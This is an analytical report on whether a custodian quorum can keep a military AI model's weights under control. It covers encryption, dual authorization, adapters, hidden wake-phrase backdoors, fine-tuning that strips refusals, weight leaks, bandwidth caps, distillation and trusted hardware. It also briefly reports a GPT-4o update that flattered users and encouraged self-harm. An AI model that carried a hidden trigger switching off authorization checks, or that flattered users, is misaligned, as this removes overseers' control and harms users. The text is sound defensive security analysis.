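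The accelerators in an enclave run only code that someone has tested and cryptographically signed. The draft bans interactive coding there, so a researcher can't open a session on the training cluster and print out weights. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights can run in the wider network under looser rules. The enclave rules would stop many of the informal copies described above, because researchers would have no ordinary way to make them.

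A developer that trains one model in several buildings normally exchanges gradients over fast links, but the draft doesn't allow a direct network connection between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. They speculate that developers might carry gradients between sites on drives once a day for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its own attempts. In the example, each site would have to send out 2 TB of gradients per day if it used 2-byte numbers.

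Sensitive operations on the weights or their keys need approval from two people, known as dual authorization. For operations on the weights, at least one approver must have the highest of the draft's five clearance levels. Two people with that clearance must also be present in the protected rooms at all times. The developer can enforce the approvals through ordinary software or by splitting a cryptographic secret between the approvers, who would then form a small quorum inside the company.

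Two approvals are a much weaker barrier than five. If 20 employees can approve a copy, and each has an independent 2% chance of being willing to help steal one, the chance that at least two are willing is about 6%. If each of the nine custodians has the same 2% chance, the chance that at least five are willing is less than one in two million. The 2% is again invented, and the chances may not be independent because willingness to help can spread through a group. Still, requiring five custodians adds little protection if two employees can copy the same weights before the custodians lock them.

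### Would the rules bind the people in charge?

The draft is about foreign intelligence services and the insiders they might recruit, and it leaves most of the important decisions to the developer. The developer decides which models are sensitive enough to need SL5 protection and which operations need two approvals, and it assigns the clearance levels. Its own chief security officer or site security manager can certify the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

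A chief executive who wanted a private copy could therefore appoint two cooperative approvers, or have staff sign a program that exports the weights. The hardware would run that program like any other signed code. The executive would still need several accomplices with the right clearances, and the tamper-evident logs required by the draft would make the copy harder to hide. These rules might deter an opportunist, but not a determined executive who can replace the people enforcing them.

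The developer could give some of these powers to outsiders. A custodian from outside the company could hold one of the two approvals, and the accelerators could be set to run only programs with an outside signature. The draft doesn't prevent this, and its option of splitting a secret would make the outside approval fairly easy to set up. The outsiders would need the expertise and time to properly review training code that changes every week, or they would be signing whatever the company sent them.

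Government help with vetting is more doubtful in the quorum example. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that private companies may need it to screen their staff well enough against foreign spies. But the quorum is supposed to restrain the operator, which in this example is the army, and involving the government could give the army's political superiors influence over who works near the weights.

The task force wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but the draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, without a change of course, AI research will probably be automated before those dates. Plaintext copies of models trained before developers adopt SL5 will already exist.

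### Destroying what is left

A developer that has already trained its model could destroy every copy except the encrypted one, in front of witnesses. If the copies are on ordinary drives, it could shred the drives. If it has encrypted all its checkpoints from the beginning, it can destroy the key instead, which makes petabytes of files unreadable at once. This works only if nobody has kept the key or a decrypted file. RAND's advice for SL5 includes making keys impossible to recover, even through a backup.

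Witnesses can also test whether a drive still holds old data without destroying the drive. In a proof of secure erasure, they fill the drive with random data and then ask for some of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so the machine can store all of it only by overwriting everything else.

If the company secretly keeps the 0.5 TB compressed model on a 100 TB drive, the machine has no room for 0.5% of the random data. If the witnesses then ask for 1,000 randomly chosen blocks, the chance that the machine still has all of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. They could eliminate that chance by asking for every block. The test works only if the witnesses know the drive's true capacity and the machine has no hidden storage and no way to fetch the missing blocks from elsewhere.

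A successful test proves that this drive no longer holds the model, but the developer may already have copied the file to another drive. To rule that out, the witnesses would need a record of every copy made since training began, and the best way to get one is to control the training environment from the start. Counting computation would not help much, because running a hidden copy takes only about eight GPUs, which is far easier to conceal than a second training run.

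Witnessed destruction is still worth doing. It removes forgotten copies that a thief might find. If the developer has formally declared that no other copies exist, finding one later is evidence of deception. But destruction also leaves the developer without a readable model to repair or improve, so one that expects to supply updates has a legitimate reason to keep a copy.

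## Fine-tuning and updates after the lock is in place

The army will want to change the model after the custodians have locked it. It may buy a new type of drone, or find in an exercise that the model makes a dangerous mistake. Someone then has to fine-tune the model. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, as the original training did, so the example model needs the same 16 TB of training state, and its weights are in plaintext throughout.

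### Adapters need the base model too

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behavior of a larger model. The most common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a matrix of weights *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

If *W* is 16,384 by 16,384, it has about 268 million numbers. In a rank-16 adapter, *A* has 16 rows of 16,384 numbers and *B* has 16,384 rows of 16, which makes

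2 × 16 × 16,384 = 524,288

numbers in total, or 0.2% of the matrix. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole 2 TB model would be about 4 GB.

The two-by-two layer shows why such a small file still depends on the large one. Its rows are (2, 3) and (1, 4), the inputs are 5 and 1, and the targets are 12 and 10. A rank-1 adapter on this layer starts with *A* = (0.1, 0.5) and *B* = (0, 0). *A* turns the inputs into a single number, 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and *B* multiplies it by zero, so the outputs start at 13 and 9 and the errors are 1 and −1. The gradient for *B* is each error times that number, again 1 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, *B* becomes (−0.1, 0.1) and the outputs move to 12.9 and 9.1. The four frozen weights haven't changed, but the chip needed them to compute the outputs and the errors.

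Training an adapter uses the base model's frozen weights in the backward pass as well as the forward pass, because the chip needs the later layers' weights to compute gradients for an adapter in an earlier layer. Adapter training saves a lot of memory, because the optimizer keeps averages only for the adapter's weights, but some machine still has to hold the entire base model in plaintext. RAND's narrow interfaces could hide the weights from the engineer, though not from whoever controls the machine behind the interface.

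Adapters also open a gap in the quorum's control. Serving software can add one to a running model without changing the encrypted file. If the custodians approve only that file, the army can change the model's behavior with a 4 GB adapter that no custodian has seen. The approval rule has to cover adapters too, and something other than the army's own software has to enforce it.

### One update, step by step

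Suppose the company destroyed its readable copies in front of witnesses, and the army now asks for version 2.

| Step | What happens | Who holds plaintext | Who knows a data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt | Five custodians jointly unwrap version 1's data key for the company | The company | The company (version 1) |
| Train | The company fine-tunes the model and saves checkpoints | The company | The company (version 1) |
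| Test | The company and outside testers try version 2 | The company, and any testers who receive the file itself | The company (version 1) |
| Re-encrypt | The company's software picks a new data key, encrypts version 2 and wraps the key with the custodians' public key | The company, until it deletes every copy | The company (both versions), until it erases the keys |
| Distribute | The company sends the encrypted file and the wrapped key to the army | Nobody new | Nobody new |
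| Load | Five custodians approve an unlock | The army as well | The army as well (version 2) |

The custodians act only in the first and last steps. Anyone can wrap a key with the custodians' public key, so the company can lock version 2 without them, and the procedure doesn't require it to erase the new data key or the plaintext. A single update therefore undoes the witnessed destruction, and the witnesses have to oversee it again. A company that never destroyed its copy can skip the first step and make the update without the custodians.

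Each version needs its own data key. If the company reused the old one, anybody who had kept it from an earlier unlock, including the army, could open version 2 without permission. Frequent updates also create more copies that might leak. If the company updates the model monthly and leaves ten new copies behind each time, it has 120 more after a year. At the illustrative 0.5% risk per copy used earlier, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 45%.

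### Earlier versions still work

After version 2 is made, the old file and its wrapped key still exist, so any five of the nine custodians can still open version 1. Even if they switch to a new wrapping key, their old shares would still unwrap any saved copy of the old wrapped data key. To retire version 1, at least five custodians have to destroy their old shares, leaving no more than four, though this doesn't affect any plaintext copy.

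*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could restore the previous version because it ran the model on servers it controlled. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can download the weights, and the model had over 3 million downloads a month.

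An army with a plaintext copy is in the same position as those downloaders. If version 2 adds a requirement for approval by five officials, a commander who dislikes it can keep using version 1.

### What the custodians can verify

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 32-byte hash, and changing one bit of a 2 TB file produces a completely different hash. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular signing key vouched for that hash. Together, the hash and signature let the custodians confirm that the army is loading exactly the file the testers examined, and that the company released it.

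Neither tool shows what the weights do, and inspecting the numbers doesn't help much, because two versions of a model can have different weights throughout and still produce all the same outputs, apart from rounding. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

Weights can also hide abilities. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, built small language models with a second set of abilities that appears only when someone rearranges about 5% of the weights in a secret way. One model memorized 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them in the secret arrangement but none in the ordinary one. A simple test of the weights' sizes partly identified which weights were involved, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of about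 54%, but didn't reveal how to rearrange them. The method was meant for access control, but a dishonest developer could use it to hide something from the custodians.

Testing the model's behavior is more informative. If testers give it 3,000 unauthorized orders and it refuses every one, they can be about 95% confident that it would obey fewer than 0.1% of similar orders. This result doesn't apply to orders containing a secret phrase. Five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 3 × 10²³ sequences, so testers have essentially no chance of finding the right one by chance. Making a model respond to such a phrase is not difficult. *Identity Lock* (2025) describes fine-tuning models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to answer accurately only after the right "wake words". A phrase that switched off an authorization check could work the same way, and an update could introduce it into a model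 that originally had no such phrase.

### Approving the recipe instead of the result

The custodians could approve the way the company makes an update as well as the finished file. They would agree on a recipe consisting of the training program, its settings, and the hashes of the starting weights and the training data. The hardware would run the recipe in a trusted execution environment and sign a statement giving the hash of the file it produced. If that hash matched the hash of the file the army was about to load, the custodians would know that nobody had changed the data after their review or added another round of training.

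The custodians would still have to judge whether the recipe is safe. Reviewing an update is easier than reviewing the original training run, because a fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand examples. But they can't just check a sample. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that ten harmful examples were enough to make a model give harmful answers. In the *TamperBench* tests (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on harmless examples also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. The custodians would therefore need to run new behavioral tests after every update, even if everyone involved was honest. If the starting weights already contained a hidden loyalty, the new version could inherit it even if the recipe was followed perfectly.

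Attestation requires trusting the chip and its manufacturer. A cryptographic proof of training would remove that requirement and let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues consider that such proofs currently take far too much computation for runs with billions of weights and trillions of data points. Most of the research so far also covers simple properties, such as whether the training data included a particular item. A property such as "the model still requires five approvals" is much harder to express in a form that a proof can check.

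### Whether trained-in checks survive

If the army has the weights in plaintext, the remaining barrier may be the model's refusal to act without authorization. Most of the published experiments measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it to comply. They don't test refusal to act without authorization, but they are close enough to be useful because both refusals are learned.

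Before 2025, researchers had shown that short fine-tuning runs could remove a model's refusals, and others had begun to design training methods to prevent this. According to Casper and colleagues, the designers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

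Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, trying nine types of attack on 21 open models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They searched 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests, and counted only attacks that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack against it. In a smaller trial, a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93, which suggests that larger models are no more resistant.

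They also applied seven resistant-training methods to three models. Four methods made almost no difference on the two chat models, and two badly damaged the general ability of the Llama models. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did nothing for the other two. Clear gains appeared only when the attacker was limited to 64 steps with data that was 2% harmful, and an army with its own data center would have no reason to stop at 64 steps. One method, tuned against this weak attack, cut the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the tuned models all scored 0.82 or higher.

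Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues argue in *A Few Steps Further* (2026) that this weakness is built into the methods. They surveyed fifteen defenses and found that each prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated round of fine-tuning. The defender has to set that limit before releasing the weights, and the attacker can then train for longer. They applied six defenses to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three step sizes. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. On Llama 3.1 at the largest step size, the defended models finished within 0.013 points of the undefended one.

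However, one defense kept harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout, and in several other runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. That would be a real obstacle for a commander who needs a competent model, but it didn't happen reliably.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports a larger gain from the PATCHER method. PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for many steps, records how much each weight changed, and then trains the original to stay safe even with those changes added to its weights. Reusing the recorded changes for many training steps makes it practical to simulate long attacks. On three sets of harmful requests, PATCHER reduced the attacker's success rate by 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method.

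Those figures are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one of three harmful datasets that the experimenters used in attacks. With that dataset, the attacker's success rate on one set of requests was 18%, against 56% for ordinary safety training. With another dataset it was 71% against 76%, and an attacker who can choose the data would choose that one. PATCHER may still prove to be an improvement, but it came out after Zloczower and colleagues ran their tests, so they didn't include it.

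### Leaving knowledge out

Another approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods withstood. This is still a small attack, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs, but O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good enough data would be a greater obstacle than the computing. The filtered models could also use the missing facts when someone supplied them in the prompt. No defense withstood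 fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

When Rosati and colleagues retested two of these models in October 2026, much of the advantage disappeared. They first made a change to the filtered model's weights that took little compute and left its outputs the same, then fine-tuned it for 293 steps. It reached 69% accuracy on the questions it was trained on, the same as the unfiltered model and up from 59% without the change. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered model. They conclude that the filtered model's original resistance came from how its weights happened to represent the function it computes.

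That seems a little too strong, because the altered filtered model scored 54% on new questions and the ordinary unfiltered one scored 60%. Some advantage may remain, though the difference is uncertain with three runs of each, and the test was much shorter than the original one. The result still shows that slow learning in one experiment doesn't guarantee slow learning against an attacker who prepares the weights first. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) sets out theoretical limits on slowing down harmful fine-tuning, and suggests cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture as more promising directions.

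Filtering would be a poor fit for an authorization check even if it worked perfectly. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to help with precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but not with tendencies such as willingness to comply with a harmful request. The military model has to know how to direct drones to do its job. The check concerns when the model is willing to direct them, and leaving documents out of the training data can't make that restriction permanent.

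### Models that need a key to perform well

Some designs try to make a copied file less useful by building the need for a key into the model. The simplest put a password in the prompt, as *Identity Lock* does. El Feghali and colleagues point out that someone who holds the weights can fine-tune such a model to show the locked behavior without the password, and that a small number of examples was enough in a 2024 experiment. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) lock features such as mathematics or coding with adapters that make the model refuse them. They report that fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded. But Locket is for companies that sell chatbot subscriptions and keep the weights on their own servers, so this figure is weak evidence about attacks by an army that has the file.

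Other designs put the key into the calculation itself:

- In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the owner corrupts a small number of especially sensitive weights. The key is a list of their positions and correct values.
- *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles the numbers passing between layers unless the user has a key. The scrambling changes with every request, but in a test with six prompts the authorized answers stayed identical.
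- In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, every user's credential contains the same secret factors, encrypted under a different user key. If one user extracts and shares the factors, the owner can't shut that user out without altering the model.

El Feghali and colleagues have tested their secret rearrangement more thoroughly against people who hold the weights. The key swaps attention heads and neurons, two kinds of model component, between layers. Rearranging a finished model this way would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements together from the start. Training the keyed arrangement on every twentieth step adds about 5% to the computation. In models with 180 and 650 million parameters, the keyed arrangement learned Spanish, instruction-following or the invented biographies, while the public one didn't. The key for a model with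 100 billion parameters is about 266 kilobytes, so custodians could easily hold it in shares.

An attacker who had 90% of the key still recovered almost none of the biographies. Another attacker fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of them for 100 rounds and recovered none of the other half. This second result is weaker than it looks because the biographies are random, so learning 200 of them doesn't help a model predict the rest, whereas a model taught half of a skill often learns much of the other half too. The attacker's model also learned the first half as fast as an ordinary model did. A key of this kind might protect facts that an army couldn't find elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop the army from using its own data to train the public arrangement to direct drones.

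El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof, and say that an attacker with a lot of computing power might search for the right arrangement. An authorized operator doesn't need to search, because once the custodians release the key for one mission, the army can save the rearranged weights and run them again without the key.

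## What one authorized decryption allows

Suppose the army asks to use the 2 TB model for a three-day exercise, and five of the nine custodians agree. Whether the army has to ask again on the fourth day depends on what the custodians gave it. That could be a key, the plaintext weights, or only the ability to run the model inside hardware that hides both from it.

### The key, the weights or a run

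A data key is 32 bytes, which a clerk can write on a card as 64 letters and digits. The army already stores the encrypted file, so anyone with the card can decrypt the model again after the exercise, on any machine and as often as they like. Handing over the wrapping key would be worse, because it opens every version the company locks with it, including next year's updates.

The custodians could instead keep all the keys, decrypt the file on their own computer, and give the army the plaintext weights. The army would have to ask them to decrypt version 2, but it could run version 1 forever, because plaintext weights need no key.

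The remaining option is to release the data key only to a trusted execution environment, which decrypts the weights, runs the model on the army's requests, and erases the decrypted weights and the key when the run ends. The army is left with the encrypted file and the model's outputs.

| What five custodians release | What the army can keep | Whether the army has to ask again |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapping key | A key to every version locked with it | No, not even for updates |
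| The data key | A key to one version | Only for other versions |
| The plaintext weights | One version of the model | Only for other versions |
| A run inside protective hardware | The model's outputs | Yes, if the hardware hides the weights and ends the run |

Ending the run matters as much as hiding the weights. Serving software can keep a model loaded for months, so if nothing stops the run after three days, the army can keep using the model without copying any weights.

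Whoever controls the machines running a model can easily cut off access to it. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get a credential for its models and had used them, including one of its most capable, outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could keep any answers they had saved, but they could no longer run the models. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their use this way.

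### The single-unlock argument

The argument that one unlock is permanent has three steps:

1. Decryption turns the weights into ordinary data.
2. Anyone who can read ordinary data can copy it.
3. A copy runs without the external check.

If all three hold, the army's first approval is the only one it ever needs.

Decryption produces ordinary data on an ordinary server. The decrypted bytes are identical to the ones the company encrypted and contain no record of the quorum's conditions. The army's administrators can read them in host memory. Preventing this requires either protective hardware that hides the plaintext from the army or splitting the computation among several parties so that none of them has all the weights.

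Copying the data takes little time or equipment. A drive that writes 6 GB per second could store all 2 TB in less than six minutes. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so the custodians can't detect it by inspecting the original later. The servers' logs might show it, but the army keeps the logs. The custodians could send observers to the exercise, but the observers would have to watch every server, drive and cable for three days and then check that the memory was empty. They might well stop a lone officer, but if the army's leaders had decided to keep the model, they could order the observers out of the building.

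A decrypted copy runs without the external check if that check was attached to the encrypted file. A trained-in check would remain in the copy until someone fine-tuned it away, and an external check attached to other equipment might still limit what the copy could do. For example, if every drone's flight computer accepted only orders signed by several officials, a private copy of the model could plan an attack but couldn't launch the drones. The army also owns the drones and could replace those computers, but replacing thousands of them would take far more time and people than copying a file.

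### Changing the locks afterward

Changing the keys won't help custodians who suspect that the army has kept a plaintext copy. In the earlier four-bit example, the weight 2 is 0010 in binary, and the key stream 1011 turned it into 1001. If the custodians re-encrypt the weight with a new stream, 0110, the stored number becomes 0100, but the army's copy still contains 0010.

Changing keys does help when an attacker has only part of what they need. An old data key can't open a file encrypted under a new one, and a new wrapping key protects the versions the company locks later. Withdrawing a custodian's share removes that person from future decisions. Shamir's scheme also lets the custodians replace all nine shares without changing the key, so a thief who has stolen four old shares can't complete the set with a new share.

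These measures affect only files and shares that the custodians can still reach, or unlocks that haven't happened yet. A bank can cancel a stolen card because the shop contacts the bank before each sale, but a plaintext model runs without contacting anyone, so the custodians can't disable a copy they can't reach.

### Two leaks through approved recipients

Both leaks that RAND cited, of models from Meta and Mistral, began with people the developers had given access to.

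Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It approved access case by case for academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society, according to VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Approved recipients could download the weights. On March 3, about a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan. The files were soon available through several torrents, which let users download files from one another's computers, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

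A programmer known as shawwn told The Verge that the torrent accidentally included the personal download link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link delivered the files straight from Meta at 220 MB per second. At 2 bytes per parameter, the four models total 236 GB, which takes about 18 minutes to download at that speed. By shawwn's account, Meta shut off the link within two hours of shawwn publicizing it. Ninety minutes after deciding to get around the shutoff, shawwn had put a complete copy on another company's storage service. Revoking the link stopped further downloads through it, but people who had already used it still had the files.

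On March 20, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub about shawwn's download tool. GitHub applied it to 403 repositories, the original and its copies. The notice had no effect on torrents or private disks. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) that June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley described the model as available to anyone in the world. They asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to limit the damage. Shawwn thought Meta could probably identify the leaker because each approved person had an individual link. Identifying the leaker might deter others, but it wouldn't recover the files.

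On about January 28, 2024, a user called miqudev uploaded the Mistral model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the name *miqu-1-70b*. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported. The three compressed files were only 25 to 49 GB each. Someone soon converted the model back to an uncompressed format, which made it easier for others to modify.

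Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but he didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the files, which were still there about a year later. In a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, some users had already promised to upload the model again or share it by torrent if it disappeared. The user wolfram offers *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, a larger model made by repeating and interleaving miqu's layers, with a note that it contains leaked weights. This larger model was still available in 2026.

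Meta tried to recall LLaMA's weights within hours and failed. Mistral didn't try, so only the LLaMA case tests whether a developer can recall its weights. Hobbyists wanted to share both models, but an army with a secret copy would have no reason to publish it, so that copy would be less likely to spread or be discovered. Mistral's watermark could help trace a copy that someone had found, but it couldn't reveal one on a closed military network.

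### Capping how fast data can leave

A developer can also slow copying by limiting the connection's speed. The example model is 16 trillion bits, so copying it out takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. A slow enough connection gives security staff time to notice the theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes preliminary caps of this kind around the company's weights.

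Hardware enforces the SL5 draft standard's cap on Weight Enclaves, so the limit holds even if nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues leave the number to the developer, who chooses it based on the model's size and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long.

This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, as they usually are for text. At about 4 bytes per token, a connection of 1 megabit per second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens per second, enough for 300 users who each receive 100 tokens per second. To stay under a tighter cap, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses, or sending only the information someone needs. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses much better than weights, which allows stricter limits. For the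 most capable models, it proposes letting out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text.

The same cap gives very different protection to other files:

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
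| An 8-billion-parameter drone model | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 36 hours |
| Ten billion tokens of text | 40 GB | 5 minutes | 3.7 days |
| A data key | 32 bytes | Under a microsecond | A quarter of a millisecond |

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB. But a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the 32-byte data key. The encrypted file may be easy to get, because encryption lets people store it in less secure places. Limiting how fast the weights can leave the data center therefore achieves little unless something also keeps the key from leaving.

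A cap is even weaker against an army that owns the building. It stops data from getting out, but the army can use the weights on site. Its technicians could run a cable around the cap to eight GPUs in the next room, or carry a drive there. Cloud computing raises a similar problem. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as the companies that own the computers they are on. In the quorum example, the army that the custodians want to restrain owns the computers.

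The cap would be much more useful if someone independent of the army owned the data center and the army connected to it from outside. The army would then have to break in or persuade an insider to help. But the army would also depend on that connection in a war, and the arrangement wouldn't work for drones that carry their models on board.

### Copying abilities through outputs

The army can see the model's outputs even if it never sees the weights. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers token by token. The student ends up with different weights but some of the teacher's abilities.

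In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies named six companies, according to MeriTalk: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Ten billion tokens would take up about 40 GB, or 2% of the size of the example model. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, that much text could get out in less than four days.

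Token counts don't measure how capable the student models are. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of a student's ability comes from distillation and how much from the developers' own work, a point Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* makes about Moonshot's Kimi models. These companies also have research teams and training clusters, which an army might have to hire or build. Distillation is a slower and less certain way around a quorum than copying the weights.

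*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that a teacher model's refusals could keep a student model from acquiring dangerous abilities. This wouldn't help much here, because a military model has to answer the requests that interest the army. Outputs from approved missions would also teach a student little about refusing, because the teacher carried out its orders in all of them. The student might learn how to direct drones without learning to ask for authorization first.

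The same paper also warns of a more direct attack, citing a 2024 experiment in which repeated queries to a model revealed approximate weights or details of its architecture. The custodians could limit the number of requests in each approved run and look for suspicious patterns in the prompts. But a commander planning a real operation may have good reasons to ask thousands of questions, which the custodians would find hard to distinguish from collecting training data.

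### What a private copy still needs

To turn a private copy of the weights into a working military force, someone still needs chips, software to connect the model to the drones, and people willing to run it. The copy also becomes outdated as other models improve.

Getting enough chips is a serious obstacle for some thieves. By shawwn's estimate, running LLaMA's largest version took only one A100 GPU, which cost about $2 an hour to rent. The example model needs at least eight much newer GPUs per replica, and more to serve many units at once. Training a new model takes far more chips. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. A shortage like this may keep an army from replacing its model, but not from running a copy on the GPUs it already uses for approved missions.

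A foreign thief would also have to write software to connect the model to unfamiliar drones, radios and sensors. The army will already have written that software for its authorized missions, and can reuse it unless the custodians control some part of the system other than the weights.

The need for willing people is a better safeguard, because someone has to make the copy, start it, and keep quiet. The more people who know, the more likely it is that one of them reports it. If each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that nobody reports it is 64% with two people and about 11% (0.8¹⁰) with ten. But copying a file and running it takes far fewer people than an ordinary coup, and the model itself could do some of the engineering.

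How quickly a copy ages is easier to measure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer could match a two-year-old copy with about an eighth of the original computing. The copy would still be as capable as it was on the day of the unlock, and the army could fine-tune it or supply new information in prompts.

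Aging is therefore most useful against a commander who plans to keep a copy for years and expects to face forces with newer models. A coup may be over in days, and an old copy could be enough for one if the country's other forces have no comparable AI or need the same custodians' approval to start theirs.

### When one unlock would not be permanent

For the army to need a new approval after the exercise, several things have to be true:

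- The army can't read the data key or the weights during the run, even by opening the machines. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against.
- The hardware stops the run at the agreed time and erases the weights, and can't start again without fresh approval. Licenses for each run are one way to arrange this.
- The army can't get another readable copy from the developer, a tester or a backup.
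- The outputs of the approved runs are too few or too narrow to train a good enough substitute.

Even if the army can read the weights, the unlock could be temporary in practice, provided the copy is useless without something the army can't supply itself. That might be signed orders for the drones, or computing in a data center the army doesn't control. The custodians would have to set up this dependency before the first unlock, because afterward the army could refuse it.

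## Hardware that keeps decrypted weights from being copied

For the army to run the model for three days and keep only the answers, the machine has to hide the decrypted weights from its owner, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to do. A TEE hides its memory from the operating system and disables debugging tools, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Companies already use TEEs to put models on other people's premises. NVIDIA says, for example, that Dell and SpaceXAI use its hardware to protect proprietary weights in business customers' own data centers.

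### From start-up to erasure

Suppose the army's servers combine NVIDIA GPUs with CPUs that support a TEE. One approved run would go through these steps:

1. The server starts. Before each piece of software runs, the hardware records a hash of it. These hashes, called measurements, cover the firmware, the operating system and the program that will load the model.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode, runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and agrees on a secret session key with the driver on the CPU. From then on, the two encrypt everything they send each other.
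3. The loading program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The CPU and GPU sign their measurements with keys that trace back to secrets built into the chips at the factory. The resulting attestation also includes the program's public key.
4. A key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the data key under the program's public key and sends it.
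6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE, loads them onto the GPUs and answers the army's requests.
7. At the end of the run, someone shuts down the TEE and resets the GPUs, which destroys the session keys and clears the memory.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the GPU's part in this sequence, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the key release.

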